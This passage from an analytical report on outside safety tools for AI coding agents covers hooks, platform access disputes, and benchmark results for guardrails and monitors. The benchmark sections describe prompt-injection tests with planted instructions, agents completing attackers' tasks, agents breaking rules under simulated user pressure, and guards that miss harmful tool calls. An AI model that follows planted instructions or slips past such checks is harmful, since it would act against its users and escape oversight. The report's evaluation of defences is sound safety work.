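An outside tool for Bob can therefore block a file edit before it happens. After the edit, the tool can run tests and record the results, but it cannot halt the agent through that hook. Eisele recommends leaving the final decision to the software project's automated checks on proposed changes, which run separately from the agent.

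### Hooks as terms of access

Several competing agents now offer hooks, which makes it practical for one company to protect all of them. *AI Hooks for Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a product from GitGuardian, McDaniel's employer, that uses hooks in those three agents to keep passwords and access keys away from them. Prismor covers the same three agents.

Agents differ in the access they give tools. In Claude Code, a hook can run a command on the computer, contact a web address, call an MCP tool, query a language model or start a subagent. These options support most of the checking methods already described, from fixed rules to model judges. Bob's first release supports command hooks. This narrower choice need not limit what a tool can work out, because a command can start almost any program. The events that trigger a hook matter more, because a tool cannot stop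 an action if the harness contacts it only afterwards.

Agent makers also decide whether to improve this access. A company selling an outside tool could make its own program more reliable, but only Anthropic could add the setting that lets Claude Code block an action when a hook fails.

A toolmaker can depend less on the agent's maker by using the operating system instead, but Microsoft and Apple decide what outside software may do on their systems. Antivirus companies have dealt with this for decades, and their disputes with Microsoft show how access can widen, narrow or change form.

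### Microsoft and the Windows kernel

In 2006 the antivirus company Symantec complained to European regulators that Microsoft was unfairly limiting competition in security software. The dispute was over access to the kernel of the 64-bit editions of Windows Vista. According to Stratechery, a newsletter on technology and business, Microsoft agreed to provide a way to monitor the kernel and to let security companies turn off parts of Windows' own security centre when a customer installed a rival product. The rival companies were not yet convinced that this was enough.

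Three years later, Microsoft (2009) made a more general promise in a public undertaking to the European Commission on 16 December 2009. It agreed to document the Windows programming interfaces that its own security products used and to make them available to other companies' security products. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft could instead license it privately, royalty-free and on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In an earlier statement, Microsoft (2009) described the clause as a response to feedback from security companies.

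Microsoft promised competitors equal treatment, not kernel access as such. As the clause is worded, if Microsoft's own security products stopped using a kernel interface, the company would no longer have to offer it to competitors. Microsoft could also withdraw from the undertaking after ten years, with a year's notice.

In July 2024, after a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, Microsoft still described itself as bound by its understanding with the European Commission. Brussels Signal's *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage* (2024) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that, because of this understanding, Microsoft could not legally wall off Windows as Apple does its system. The Commission rejected this, and its spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and to adapt its security within competition law, and that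 the company had never raised security concerns about the matter with the Commission.

The undertaking's text favors the Commission in this argument. Microsoft could have closed the kernel to all security products, including its own, and offered them all a safer interface. But while the undertaking lasted, it could not keep an interface for its own security products and deny it to competitors. Building the safer interface was a large job, though, and Microsoft began it only after the outage.

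### The new Windows interface

Microsoft released the result, the Windows endpoint security platform, for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Security products that use it run in user mode, the less privileged part of the system where ordinary applications run. Windows notifies them of activity involving files, processes, the registry (a database of settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of system resources. The products can then block that activity. If a security product causes problems during startup, Windows has recovery measures to get the computer running again.

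The security argument for this change is strong, because a fault in the kernel can bring down the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary application usually affects only that application. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told Cybersecurity Dive, in an article on Channel Dive, that the 2024 outage would probably have been much less severe if CrowdStrike's process had run in user mode.

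Experts in the same article, which predates the release, named several drawbacks of moving out of the kernel. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in how Windows works, explained that a kernel driver can stop a new process before it does anything, but user-mode software was notified only afterwards, so a harmful process that ran very briefly might finish first. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, warned that a user-mode security product has no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware has an equal chance to disable it. Anscombe worried that if slower checks slowed down their computers, customers would turn protections off.

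The released platform may answer some of these objections. Microsoft's *What's next* states that security products can block events as well as receive notifications about them, which addresses at least part of Yosifovich's concern. Independent tests would have to show whether the blocking is fast enough and how well the products resist tampering.

For now, security companies do not have to choose between the two. Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, describes the move as partial. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release versions that use the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix, TrendAI and Microsoft itself plan to follow in the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Alex Ionescu, presents the new platform as an addition to the kernel protection the company's customers already have. Anscombe had predicted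 such a mixture.

Microsoft involved the large security companies in the design, which Cimpanu interprets as a way to avoid accusations of favouring its own product, Defender. The schedule is some evidence of equal treatment, since Microsoft plans only a preview of Defender's version for early 2027, after Bitdefender and Sophos expect to have released theirs.

Smaller companies had less influence. Anscombe said that only a dozen or so of the roughly 100 members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a programme for security partners, worked closely on the change. Participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and most of the companies Cybersecurity Dive contacted declined to be interviewed. When the platform entered private preview in 2025, Microsoft offered it to selected members of the programme, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*.

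To qualify for membership, a company must have a commercially available product that detects, prevents and removes malicious software in real time. It must also have a good reputation in the antimalware industry, sign a non-disclosure agreement and pass an independent laboratory test every year, and Microsoft may still turn it down. These conditions help keep careless or malicious software out of a sensitive part of Windows. They would also be hard for a new open-source project to meet, and a tool that checks an agent's commands may not count as antimalware. Whatever the final rules for the new platform, a platform owner can determine who helps design the access by defining what counts as a security company.

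### Ad blockers and Chrome's Manifest V3

Google's Chrome browser used to let an ad blocker's own code examine each request a web page made and decide whether to block it. Manifest V3, Chrome's newer set of extension rules, removes that ability from ordinary extensions. An ad blocker now gives Chrome a list of filtering rules, and Chrome applies them.

Google's reasons were privacy, security and speed. An extension that examines every request can slow down every page and learn a great deal about the user, which a malicious extension could misuse. If Chrome does the matching, the extension can block requests without reading them. Makers of ad blockers objected that the lists had size limits and that some of their blocking methods needed a program to make decisions while the page was loading. They also pointed to a conflict of interest, since Google earns most of its money from advertising.

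How much users lose depends on how their blocker works. Much ad blocking is done by comparing web addresses with a list, which Chrome can do as well as an extension can. Users lose more if their blocker adapts to what is happening on the page.

The same distinction would matter if an agent maker replaced hooks with lists of rules. A rule against deleting a whole disk would still work, but a language-model judge would not, and AgentTrust's search for dangerous sequences would work only if the harness also kept a history of the session. Users would benefit because an outside program would no longer receive every command their agents ran. But the agent's maker would then decide which kinds of checks were possible, as well as which events a tool could check.

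### Axel Springer v. Eyeo

Businesses can also sue the makers of tools that affect them. The German publisher Axel Springer has been suing Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, since 2015. Springer first argued that the ad blocker broke competition law, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in Eyeo's favour in April 2018. The next year Springer sued again, this time under copyright law (IP Helpdesk, *Copyright dispute Axel Springer v Adblock Plus*, 2024).

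The copyright case concerns what happens after a page reaches the user's computer. A browser builds a working model of the page from the publisher's code and uses it to draw the page on the screen. An ad blocker can change that model so that the advertisements do not appear. The publisher's own copy stays the same, and other readers still get the advertisements. According to the FSFE (2025), a European group that campaigns for free software, Springer argued that its page code contains control elements and so counts as a protected computer program. Changing the program without permission would then infringe copyright.

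Two Hamburg courts rejected this argument, the higher one in 2023. On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the 2023 decision, at least in part, and sent the case back for a new hearing. *German Federal Court refers ad blocker case back* (nrfdigitalteam, 2025) identifies the status of the structures that the browser generates as the central issue. According to Particle.news' *Germany’s Top Court Revives Axel Springer’s Case Against Adblock Plus*, the federal court held that the Hamburg court could not simply rule out copyright protection for such code.

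The ruling left the Hamburg court to settle the technical facts and decide whether they amount to an infringement. It neither made ad blockers illegal nor established that users may alter a page as they like. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned that a final answer could take years. AdGuard's *Revived anti-ad blocking lawsuit* presents the case as a threat to millions of ordinary users, though AdGuard makes an ad blocker and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

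For agent safety tools, the legal risk probably depends on how they connect to the agent. A tool that uses a hook relies on an interface the agent's maker offers, and it can stop a tool call without altering the agent's code. A tool that changes a running agent from outside, because the maker offers no hook, would be closer to the conduct that Springer complains about. This legal uncertainty would make toolmakers even more dependent on official access.

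### Security reasons and competition complaints

Platform owners have good reasons to restrict access, but those reasons are stronger on some platforms than on others. In the Windows kernel, another company's mistake can crash the computer. A hook in an agent's harness is less dangerous in that respect, since a failure typically stops the agent's work or lets an action through unchecked. The greater worry with hooks is that they can expose commands and file contents to another company's program. An agent maker could reasonably require the user's consent or limit the data a hook passes on, but a complete ban would be harder to justify on security grounds.

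The competition complaint is strongest when the platform owner has a rival product or loses money when the outside tool works. Microsoft sells security software, and Google sells advertising. An agent maker may sell its own safety features, or may prefer that customers not see how often an outside tool has to intervene. A restriction can serve both security and the owner's business, so the owner's motives are a poor guide to whether it is justified. It is better to check whether the restriction also applies to the owner's own products, which is the principle behind Microsoft's 2009 undertaking.

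That principle can apply only partly to agents. An agent maker could give outside tools the same access to tool calls and session history that its own permission system has, and some proposals for a right of access would require something similar. But the maker could not give those tools an equal chance to shape the model's behaviour without letting other companies take part in training.

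## How well the tools work in tests

A safety tool that can check every action an agent takes may still misjudge some of them. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. A tool could get one of these rates to zero simply by flagging every action or flagging none, so each rate means little without the other.

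### AgentTrust's 300 scenarios

Yang tested AgentTrust on 300 proposed actions, 50 in each of six categories such as file operations and exposed credentials. The correct verdict was allow for 133, warn for 38 and block for 129. Yang compared the tool's rules with three alternatives: a list of 50 text patterns, the model DeepSeek-V3 acting as a judge, and NeMo Guardrails running on DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Correct verdicts | False positives | Misses |
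|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 patterns | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| AgentTrust plus DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |

A warning on a harmless action counts as a false positive, while a warning on a dangerous action counts as a miss because the action still runs. AgentTrust had false positives on 3 of the 133 harmless actions and missed 7 of the 129 dangerous ones, so both error rates are based on few cases.

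The pattern list covered well-known dangerous commands and never raised a false alarm, but it missed most other dangerous commands. NeMo Guardrails flagged nearly everything. Yang attributes this to its design for chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. But the same DeepSeek-V3 model wrongly flagged only 7.5% of harmless actions when Yang asked it directly, so how Yang adapted NeMo for this task probably matters too. The 96.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how NeMo performs in the applications it was built for.

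In the last row of the table, DeepSeek-V3 also judged every action that the rules had not blocked, including those that would not normally be sent to a model judge. Misses fell from seven to one, while false positives rose from three to twelve. In a pilot, Yang used the model only when the rules had returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added about 30% of the extra false positives.

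Yang wrote the 300 scenarios, labelled them against written criteria and used them to develop the rules, so the 95.0% partly measures how well the rules fit cases Yang already knew. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on the same scenarios. The next version, with 46 more rules and broader patterns, scored 94.0%.

Yang then froze the rules and wrote 630 more scenarios. When a new scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the set, which made the test less clean than it could have been. Yang published scores only for the expanded rules, which gave 95.4% correct verdicts in one table and 96.7% in another, with 2.1% false positives and 6.4% misses. Rewriting disguised commands into plain ones helped on the larger set, where misses rose to 15.7% when Yang turned that step off.

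### Different kinds of harm

A detector's score also depends on the kind of harm in the test. Mou and colleagues ran the same guards on tool calls from three collections. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, and ASB includes both prompt injection and functions that are harmful in themselves. The table gives the share of unsafe calls that each guard caught, counting borderline calls as unsafe.

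| Guard | AgentHarm (731 calls) | ASB (5,237 calls) | AgentDojo (1,220 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85% | 8% | 2% |
| ShieldAgent | 96% | 52% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 60% | 100% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 94% | 89% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which were trained on conversations, detect harm well in the user's own words but poorly when it comes from elsewhere. Qwen3Guard scores slightly higher than Llama Guard 3 on AgentHarm, but their AgentHarm results don't mean that either will protect an agent from planted instructions.

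TS-Guard's training data included calls from other parts of ASB, which may help explain its large lead there. It wasn't trained on AgentHarm or AgentDojo, but it still caught about 90% or more of the unsafe calls in each.

### What a check adds to the model's own safeguards

These tests gave each detector a fixed set of actions. In use, an outside tool has to catch the harmful actions that the model's training failed to prevent, which may be harder to recognise. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) measured what a check adds in that situation. They work at Responsible AI Labs, which makes the tool they tested.

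Four models, with their default safety settings, each did 400 tasks under four conditions, for a total of 6,400 runs. The tasks involved financial transactions, healthcare data, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which tasks were safe. The table shows how often the agents carried out an unsafe tool call.

| Condition | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
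|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check | 10.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 16.8% | 9.6% |
| Check the agent's text | 8.1% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Check the tool call | 7.7% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 5.6% |
| Check the tool call and let the agent revise its plan | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 14.0% | 4.0% |

Checking the tool call reduced unsafe actions by about 27%, and adding plan revision brought the reduction to 33%, the figure the company highlights. Both results are statistically significant. The improvement from checking text alone narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). The difference between checking text and checking tool calls is tiny and could well be chance (p = 0.744), so these results don't show that a tool should check actions rather than text. The extra benefit of plan revision could be chance too (p = 0.614).

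The results also varied by model, which the averages don't show. Checking the text worked better than checking the tool call for Claude, but worse for the other three models. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in its text, it usually doesn't make the call either. An outside tool may therefore become more or less useful when the user switches models.

RAIL Guard wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless actions, much like AgentTrust, but it left nearly three-quarters of the unsafe calls in place. The two tests are too different to rank the tools, but they suggest that a high detection score on a list of dangerous commands is a poor guide to how much harm a tool will prevent once a model has already refused the obvious cases. System administration was especially hard to protect, with the unsafe rate falling only from 21.5% to 16.5%, even with plan revision.

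### Effects on task completion

Whether a guardrail makes an agent less useful by stopping legitimate work depends heavily on what happens after it raises an alarm. Mou and colleagues compared ending the task with their own method, which returns an explanation to the agent. In both cases they used TS-Guard as the detector and tested an agent running on GPT-4o against AgentDojo's planted instructions. To end tasks, they used LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system that also has its own filter.

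| Response to an alarm | Attacker's tasks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Both responses stopped nearly all the attacks, but ending the task also left some of the user's legitimate work unfinished. When the agent received an explanation instead, it completed far more of the user's tasks than it had with no guardrail, presumably because it was no longer following the attacker. More detailed feedback also helped in another test, where attacks on an agent running Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 26% of the time when it received only a safety rating and 7% when it received the full analysis.

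Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern for symbolic guardrails, which enforce exact rules in code. They ran agents with and without the guardrails on three sets of tasks in which a language model played the user. All the agents had the rules in their instructions.

| Agent | Tasks | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
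|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails on, no run broke an enforceable rule. This follows from the design, because the same code detects and blocks violations, and the result doesn't cover rules that code cannot enforce. Agents also completed at least as many tasks with the guardrails as without them, which the design did not guarantee. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents but not for the airline agent. A blocked agent receives an error message that names the broken rule, so it can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

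When simulated users tried to make the medical agent break a rule, it did so in 62% of 50 runs without guardrails. In those runs it had eight specific functions for reaching the records. With only two general-purpose functions, it broke a rule in 78% of runs. Narrower functions therefore seem to prevent some violations even without guardrails.

Verma and colleagues also found that their checks had almost no effect on legitimate work. Task completion was 70% to 71% in all four conditions according to the paper's text, but 34% to 38% according to a chart caption. The rate changed little in either set of figures.

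Some guardrails aim mainly to improve task completion. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios of office work, such as email, calendars and customer service. About a third of the scenarios contained a complication, such as an error message, missing data or planted instructions. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 429 scenarios. The researchers then added checks for invalid inputs, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. These turned 30 of the 151 failures into successes and 2 of the successes into failures, raising the success rate from 74% to 79%.

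Most of those failures were ordinary mistakes, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts, so the result shows more about reliability than about harm. The researchers also designed the checks around failures they had seen in the same benchmark. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the scenarios, ran the checks and judged the results, although people reviewed the scenarios. The judge disagreed with human annotators on 4 of 60 sampled cases. That error rate is far higher than the published rate at which the checks disrupted good work (2 in 429, or 0.5%), so the true disruption rate may be higher. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

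### From test scores to daily alerts

Yang's 300 scenarios contain almost as many dangerous actions as harmless ones. An agent's daily work is likely to contain far fewer, and this changes what an alert means. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful, and AgentTrust's rules make errors at the same rates as in the test:

- False alarms: 999 × 2.3% ≈ 23 a day
- Harmful actions caught: 1 × 94.6% ≈ 0.95 a day
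- Chance that an alert is real: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 23) ≈ 4%

The user would get about 24 alerts a day, and roughly one in 25 would be real. In the test, 122 of 125 alerts were right, excluding the scenarios that deserved only a warning. The share would be lower in daily use because the same detector would have far more harmless actions to misjudge.

Catching more harmful actions would barely help with this problem, because even if the tool missed nothing, only about 4% of its alerts would be real. With the second opinion from DeepSeek-V3, there would be about 90 false alarms a day, and only about 1% of alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, or one false alarm a day. The rules would still miss a harmful action about once every 18 days, so a user who valued safety over convenience might reasonably accept the extra alerts.

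The benchmark rates may not hold in daily use. Yang chose many harmless actions because they resembled dangerous ones, so routine work may cause fewer false alarms. But the rules were tested on familiar scenarios, and they may wrongly flag harmless commands in an unfamiliar project. The sample is also small, with three errors in 133 cases. Even if the scenarios were a random selection of daily work, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, or roughly 10 to 60 false alarms a day. Some alerts are only warnings and don't interrupt the user.

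False positive rates can vary widely between chatbot filters. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares the built-in filters of three cloud AI platforms as of early 2025. At their strictest settings, the filters on users' prompts blocked 1, 6 and 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts. The platform that blocked 131 caught 114 of 123 malicious prompts, only two more than the platform that blocked 6. Most of the 131 were mathematics questions, so a user's false alarm rate would depend on how much mathematics they did. Determined attackers still get past detectors, and some malicious prompts in this test passed every platform's input filter.

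### What happened when researchers followed antivirus users

Antivirus researchers have dealt with the gap between test scores and daily use for much longer. In 2009, a group including Anil Somayaji of Carleton University proposed testing security software the way medical researchers test treatments, by giving it to ordinary people and tracking what happens. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) describes the first such trial, which took place in Montréal between October 2011 and April 2012.

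The researchers recruited 50 students and employees through posters and newspaper advertisements on a university campus. Each participant used a laptop with Windows 7 and the same Trend Micro antivirus product for four months. According to Microsoft's *Evaluating anti virus products with field studies*, participants bought the laptops at a discount and kept them, so they had reason to treat them as their own. Software on each laptop recorded what happened, and the researchers interviewed participants monthly and investigated possible infections.

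Over the four months, 38% of the computers encountered malware and 20% became infected, according to a press release that Information Security News reposted. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the antivirus performed worse in real life than in controlled tests. Trend Micro partly funded the work, which makes the unflattering result more credible.

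The 20% figure counts computers, not attacks, so it is not a miss rate. It also doesn't show how much the antivirus helped, because every participant had the same product and there was no unprotected group for comparison. The trial was small and took place on one campus, and Windows and antivirus products have changed a great deal since then.

Its criticisms of laboratory testing remain more relevant. A laboratory chooses which malware to include, and its selection may differ from what people encounter. In the oldest kind of test, the product scans stored files without running them, so the test cannot assess protection that works by watching how a program behaves. Newer tests involve running the malware or visiting dangerous websites, but they still leave out the user, who may ignore a warning, postpone an update or change a setting. They also don't measure how well a product explains a risk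 to the person who has to decide what to do.

In the Montréal study, computer expertise, heavy network use and peer-to-peer file sharing were all associated with malware attacks. A later study by Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, using Microsoft's data from millions of computers, found that antivirus performance varied with the user, the environment and the type of malware. Its sample was far larger, but the researchers observed whatever protection each computer already had, so differences between products could partly reflect differences between the people who chose them.

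None of the agent-tool tests described here is a field study. Yang tested single actions, Hong and colleagues simulated the users, and Naik and colleagues simulated the replies from the agent's functions. No real user had to decide whether to approve a suspicious command halfway through a job. Holding a dangerous action for review counts as a success in a benchmark, but in daily use the reviewer may approve the action.

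A trial with agents could improve on the Montréal design by adding a comparison group. A company could turn on an outside tool for a randomly chosen half of its programmers, leave the agent's built-in safeguards on for everyone and compare the harm in the two groups. The difference would include any harm from riskier work that people gave their agents because they felt protected. If serious harm is rare, though, the trial would need far more than 50 people to detect a difference.

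## How buyers can tell good tools from bad ones

Buyers who lack the time or skill to run tests like Yang's must choose a safety tool based on what its vendor and others publish. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The usual example is the market for used cars, where a bad car is called a "lemon" in American slang. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to agents that delegate work to one another. The argument also fits safety tools.

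### A market for lemons

Suppose equal numbers of good, middling and poor safety tools are on sale. A good tool is worth $120 a year to a buyer and costs its maker $90 to provide. A middling one is worth $80 and costs $60, and a poor one is worth $20 and costs $10. Buyers know these figures but cannot tell which tool is which, so they will pay no more than a tool is worth on average.

| Tools on sale | Most a buyer will pay | What happens |
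|---|---|---|
| Good, middling and poor | $73 | Makers of good tools need $90, so they leave |
| Middling and poor | $50 | Makers of middling tools need $60, so they leave |
| Poor | $20 | Makers of poor tools need only $10, so they stay |

A buyer who could recognise a good tool would pay $100 for it, and its maker would sell at that price. The sale doesn't happen because the maker cannot prove the tool is good. If most tools were good, though, the average value of a tool could stay above $90 and no maker would leave the market.

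Free tools have a similar problem. A careful maker may spend months testing a tool and attract no more users than a careless one who makes the same claims. Open-source code helps a little because experts can inspect it, but most users cannot.

### When success is an event that does not happen

Buyers can't easily tell from experience whether a safety tool works. If nothing bad happens, the tool may have prevented harm, but it's also possible that the model refused to act or that nobody attacked.

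A year without harm is weak evidence that a tool is good. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance of one attack that gets past the developer safeguards, and that a good tool stops 90% of such attacks while a poor one stops 10%. The chance of a year without harm is then 99% with the good tool and 91% with the poor one. A user who at first thought the two equally likely should be only 52% sure of having the good one after a year without harm. Ten such years would raise that to 70%, but the tool and the agent would both have changed many times by then. The evidence is weaker still if some harms, such as a stolen password, can go unnoticed.

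Users notice false alarms at once, so they can compare tools by how often the tools interrupt them, but not by how much the tools miss. This favours a tool that checks very little.

Mittal describes three standard remedies for hidden quality. Good sellers can offer evidence that bad sellers could not cheaply copy (signalling), buyers or someone acting for them can test the product (screening), or buyers can rely on the seller's record (reputation). In Mittal's model, honesty becomes the seller's best policy once a false claim costs more to keep up than it earns. Reputation is the weakest remedy for safety tools because their failures are hard to see, which leaves buyers with tests and published evidence.

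### An experiment on disclosure

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured how much published ratings help people choose AI systems. In the experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. In every round, participants could answer for themselves or pass the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time.

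The pool held three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. One group with nine lemons in its pool saw both the accuracy score and a data-quality score, which together were enough to identify every lemon.

| Lemons in the pool of ten | Scores shown | Lemons among the systems that looked good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, compared with names only |
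|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy | 1 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy | 2 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 3 of 4 | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 0 of 1 | 3.0 |

Participants who saw only the AI systems' names overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds, even though they learned within seconds whether each answer was right. Seeing the accuracy score did not make people use the AI systems more often, but it helped them pick better ones. Full disclosure helped most, but participants still delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though one available system was right 90% of the time.

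Like the accuracy score, a published detection rate can be true and still leave out much of what matters, such as the false positive rate and the tool's placement. The experiment suggests that such partial ratings help least where bad products are most common. But Erlei and colleagues kept prices fixed and simulated the products, so they tested how buyers choose, not whether good sellers leave the market. They also reported scores honestly, whereas a real vendor can choose which scores to publish.

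### DKnownAI Guard's win

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four products that screen text for attacks on agents and for harmful requests. The researchers work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, which sells DKnownAI Guard, the product that came first on both measures.

| Product | Harmful inputs blocked, of 852 (recall) | Harmless inputs allowed, of 166 (true negative rate) |
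|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

Recall is 100% minus the miss rate, and the true negative rate is 100% minus the false positive rate. DKnownAI Guard therefore missed 3.5% of the harmful inputs and wrongly blocked 9.6% of the harmless ones.

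All 1,018 inputs came from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests, so each began with a harmful label. Li and colleagues reviewed every one and judged 166 to be harmless, which makes those 166 borderline cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such cases cause more false alarms than ordinary text, so the 9.6% false-alarm rate is a poor guide to what a programmer or an office would experience.

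The labels matter more than the choice of inputs. The paper does not report how many reviewers there were, how often they agreed, or whether they knew how the products had responded. Reviewers could affect the result even if they acted in good faith. A company designs its product around its own idea of a threat, and its reviewers probably share that idea, so they will tend to label doubtful cases as the product would.

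A few doubtful cases could change the order of the top products. DKnownAI Guard blocked ten more harmful inputs than Lakera Guard and correctly allowed one more harmless input than the AWS product. If other reviewers had judged that ten of the inputs DKnownAI Guard blocked and Lakera Guard allowed were harmless, the two products would have tied on recall, at 812 of 842, and Lakera Guard would have led on harmless inputs, with 155 of 176 against 150. DKnownAI Guard also blocked 79 more harmful inputs than the AWS product and 107 more than the Microsoft product, and those gaps are too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

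Li and colleagues also had to decide what counted as a block. For Microsoft's product, they counted any harm score above zero, the most sensitive choice, which probably increased its false alarms. For Lakera Guard, they counted only high-confidence detections, which probably lowered its recall. Both choices are defensible, but a buyer using other settings might get a different ranking.

The scores also combine attacks on agents with requests for hate speech, pornography and violence, so a buyer cannot tell how well each product handles the attacks alone. No agent took any action in the test, which matters because Mou and colleagues found that a guard that recognises harmful text can still miss most harmful tool calls.

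### AgentShield's leaderboard

A public leaderboard could avoid a vendor's conflict of interest if its operators had nothing to sell. *AgentShield Benchmark* ranks seven tools on 537 cases, and its operators promise to test products independently. But the leaderboard page doesn't name the operators or say what business interests they have, so a buyer cannot tell whether they have any connection with AgentGuard, the top-ranked tool.

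AgentGuard is proprietary, and it is the only one of the seven listed under a procedure that lets vendors run the test themselves. The vendor commits to a digital fingerprint of its model. The benchmark's authority then reveals a random number that selects the cases, the vendor runs them, and a digital signature protects the results. This makes it hard to swap models or hide bad results afterwards. The procedure does not stop a vendor from studying the cases beforehand, which is a real possibility because the benchmark's operators advertise it as open and reproducible. It also relies on the unnamed authority to keep the random number secret until the vendor has committed.

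AgentGuard scored 98.4 out of 100, with no false alarms, but only 65 of the test cases were harmless requests. When a tool makes no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 65 cases that is about 4.5%, so an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day could trigger as many as about 45 false alarms daily.

The scoring formula affects the ranking too. The benchmark subtracts points for wrongly blocked requests:

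penalty = 40 × (false positive rate)^1.3

The second-placed tool, a model from the company Deepset, blocked 24 of the 65 harmless requests. It lost 11 points and still scored 87.6. Many users would uninstall a tool that refused more than a third of their legitimate requests.

Lakera Guard, which appears in both comparisons, wrongly blocked 13% of harmless inputs in the test by Li and colleagues and 42% on AgentShield. It placed second in one comparison and fourth in the other. The inputs differed and the settings may have too, so neither figure is Lakera Guard's general false positive rate.

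### How antivirus buyers got outside tests

Antivirus buyers faced the same difficulty, and specialist laboratories now do much of the testing for them. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, has tested products publicly since 2004, according to its *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026). SE Labs exposes every product to the same threats, including some it finds live on the internet during testing, according to its *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026). Vendors cannot easily tune their products in advance to threats chosen during the test.

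AMTSO, the industry's testing body, keeps a public record of such tests. Its entry for *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) gives the test an identification number, names 15 vendors and includes a statement from the laboratory. A buyer can use the entry to check whether a test cited in an advertisement took place and which vendors took part.

Laboratories can also make their awards harder to win. AVLab (2026) raised the pass mark in its malware test from 99% to 99.6%, and gives one of its awards only to products that neutralised every threat in at least three rounds. Higher pass marks become useful when nearly every product passes, as in AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), where 15 of 16 products won approval. Approval required at least 90% protection and no false alarms on common business software, and all 16 products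 met the false-alarm requirement.

AV-Comparatives' enterprise test is more demanding, and 11 of 14 products passed it in September, according to the laboratory's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). Its report on the previous round, *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test* (2025), shows how much buyers can learn from such a test. In that round, the laboratory ran 50 attacks against each of 12 products. Each attack had up to three phases: getting into one computer, spreading through the network, and stealing or damaging data. An attack continued to the next phase unless the product stopped it.

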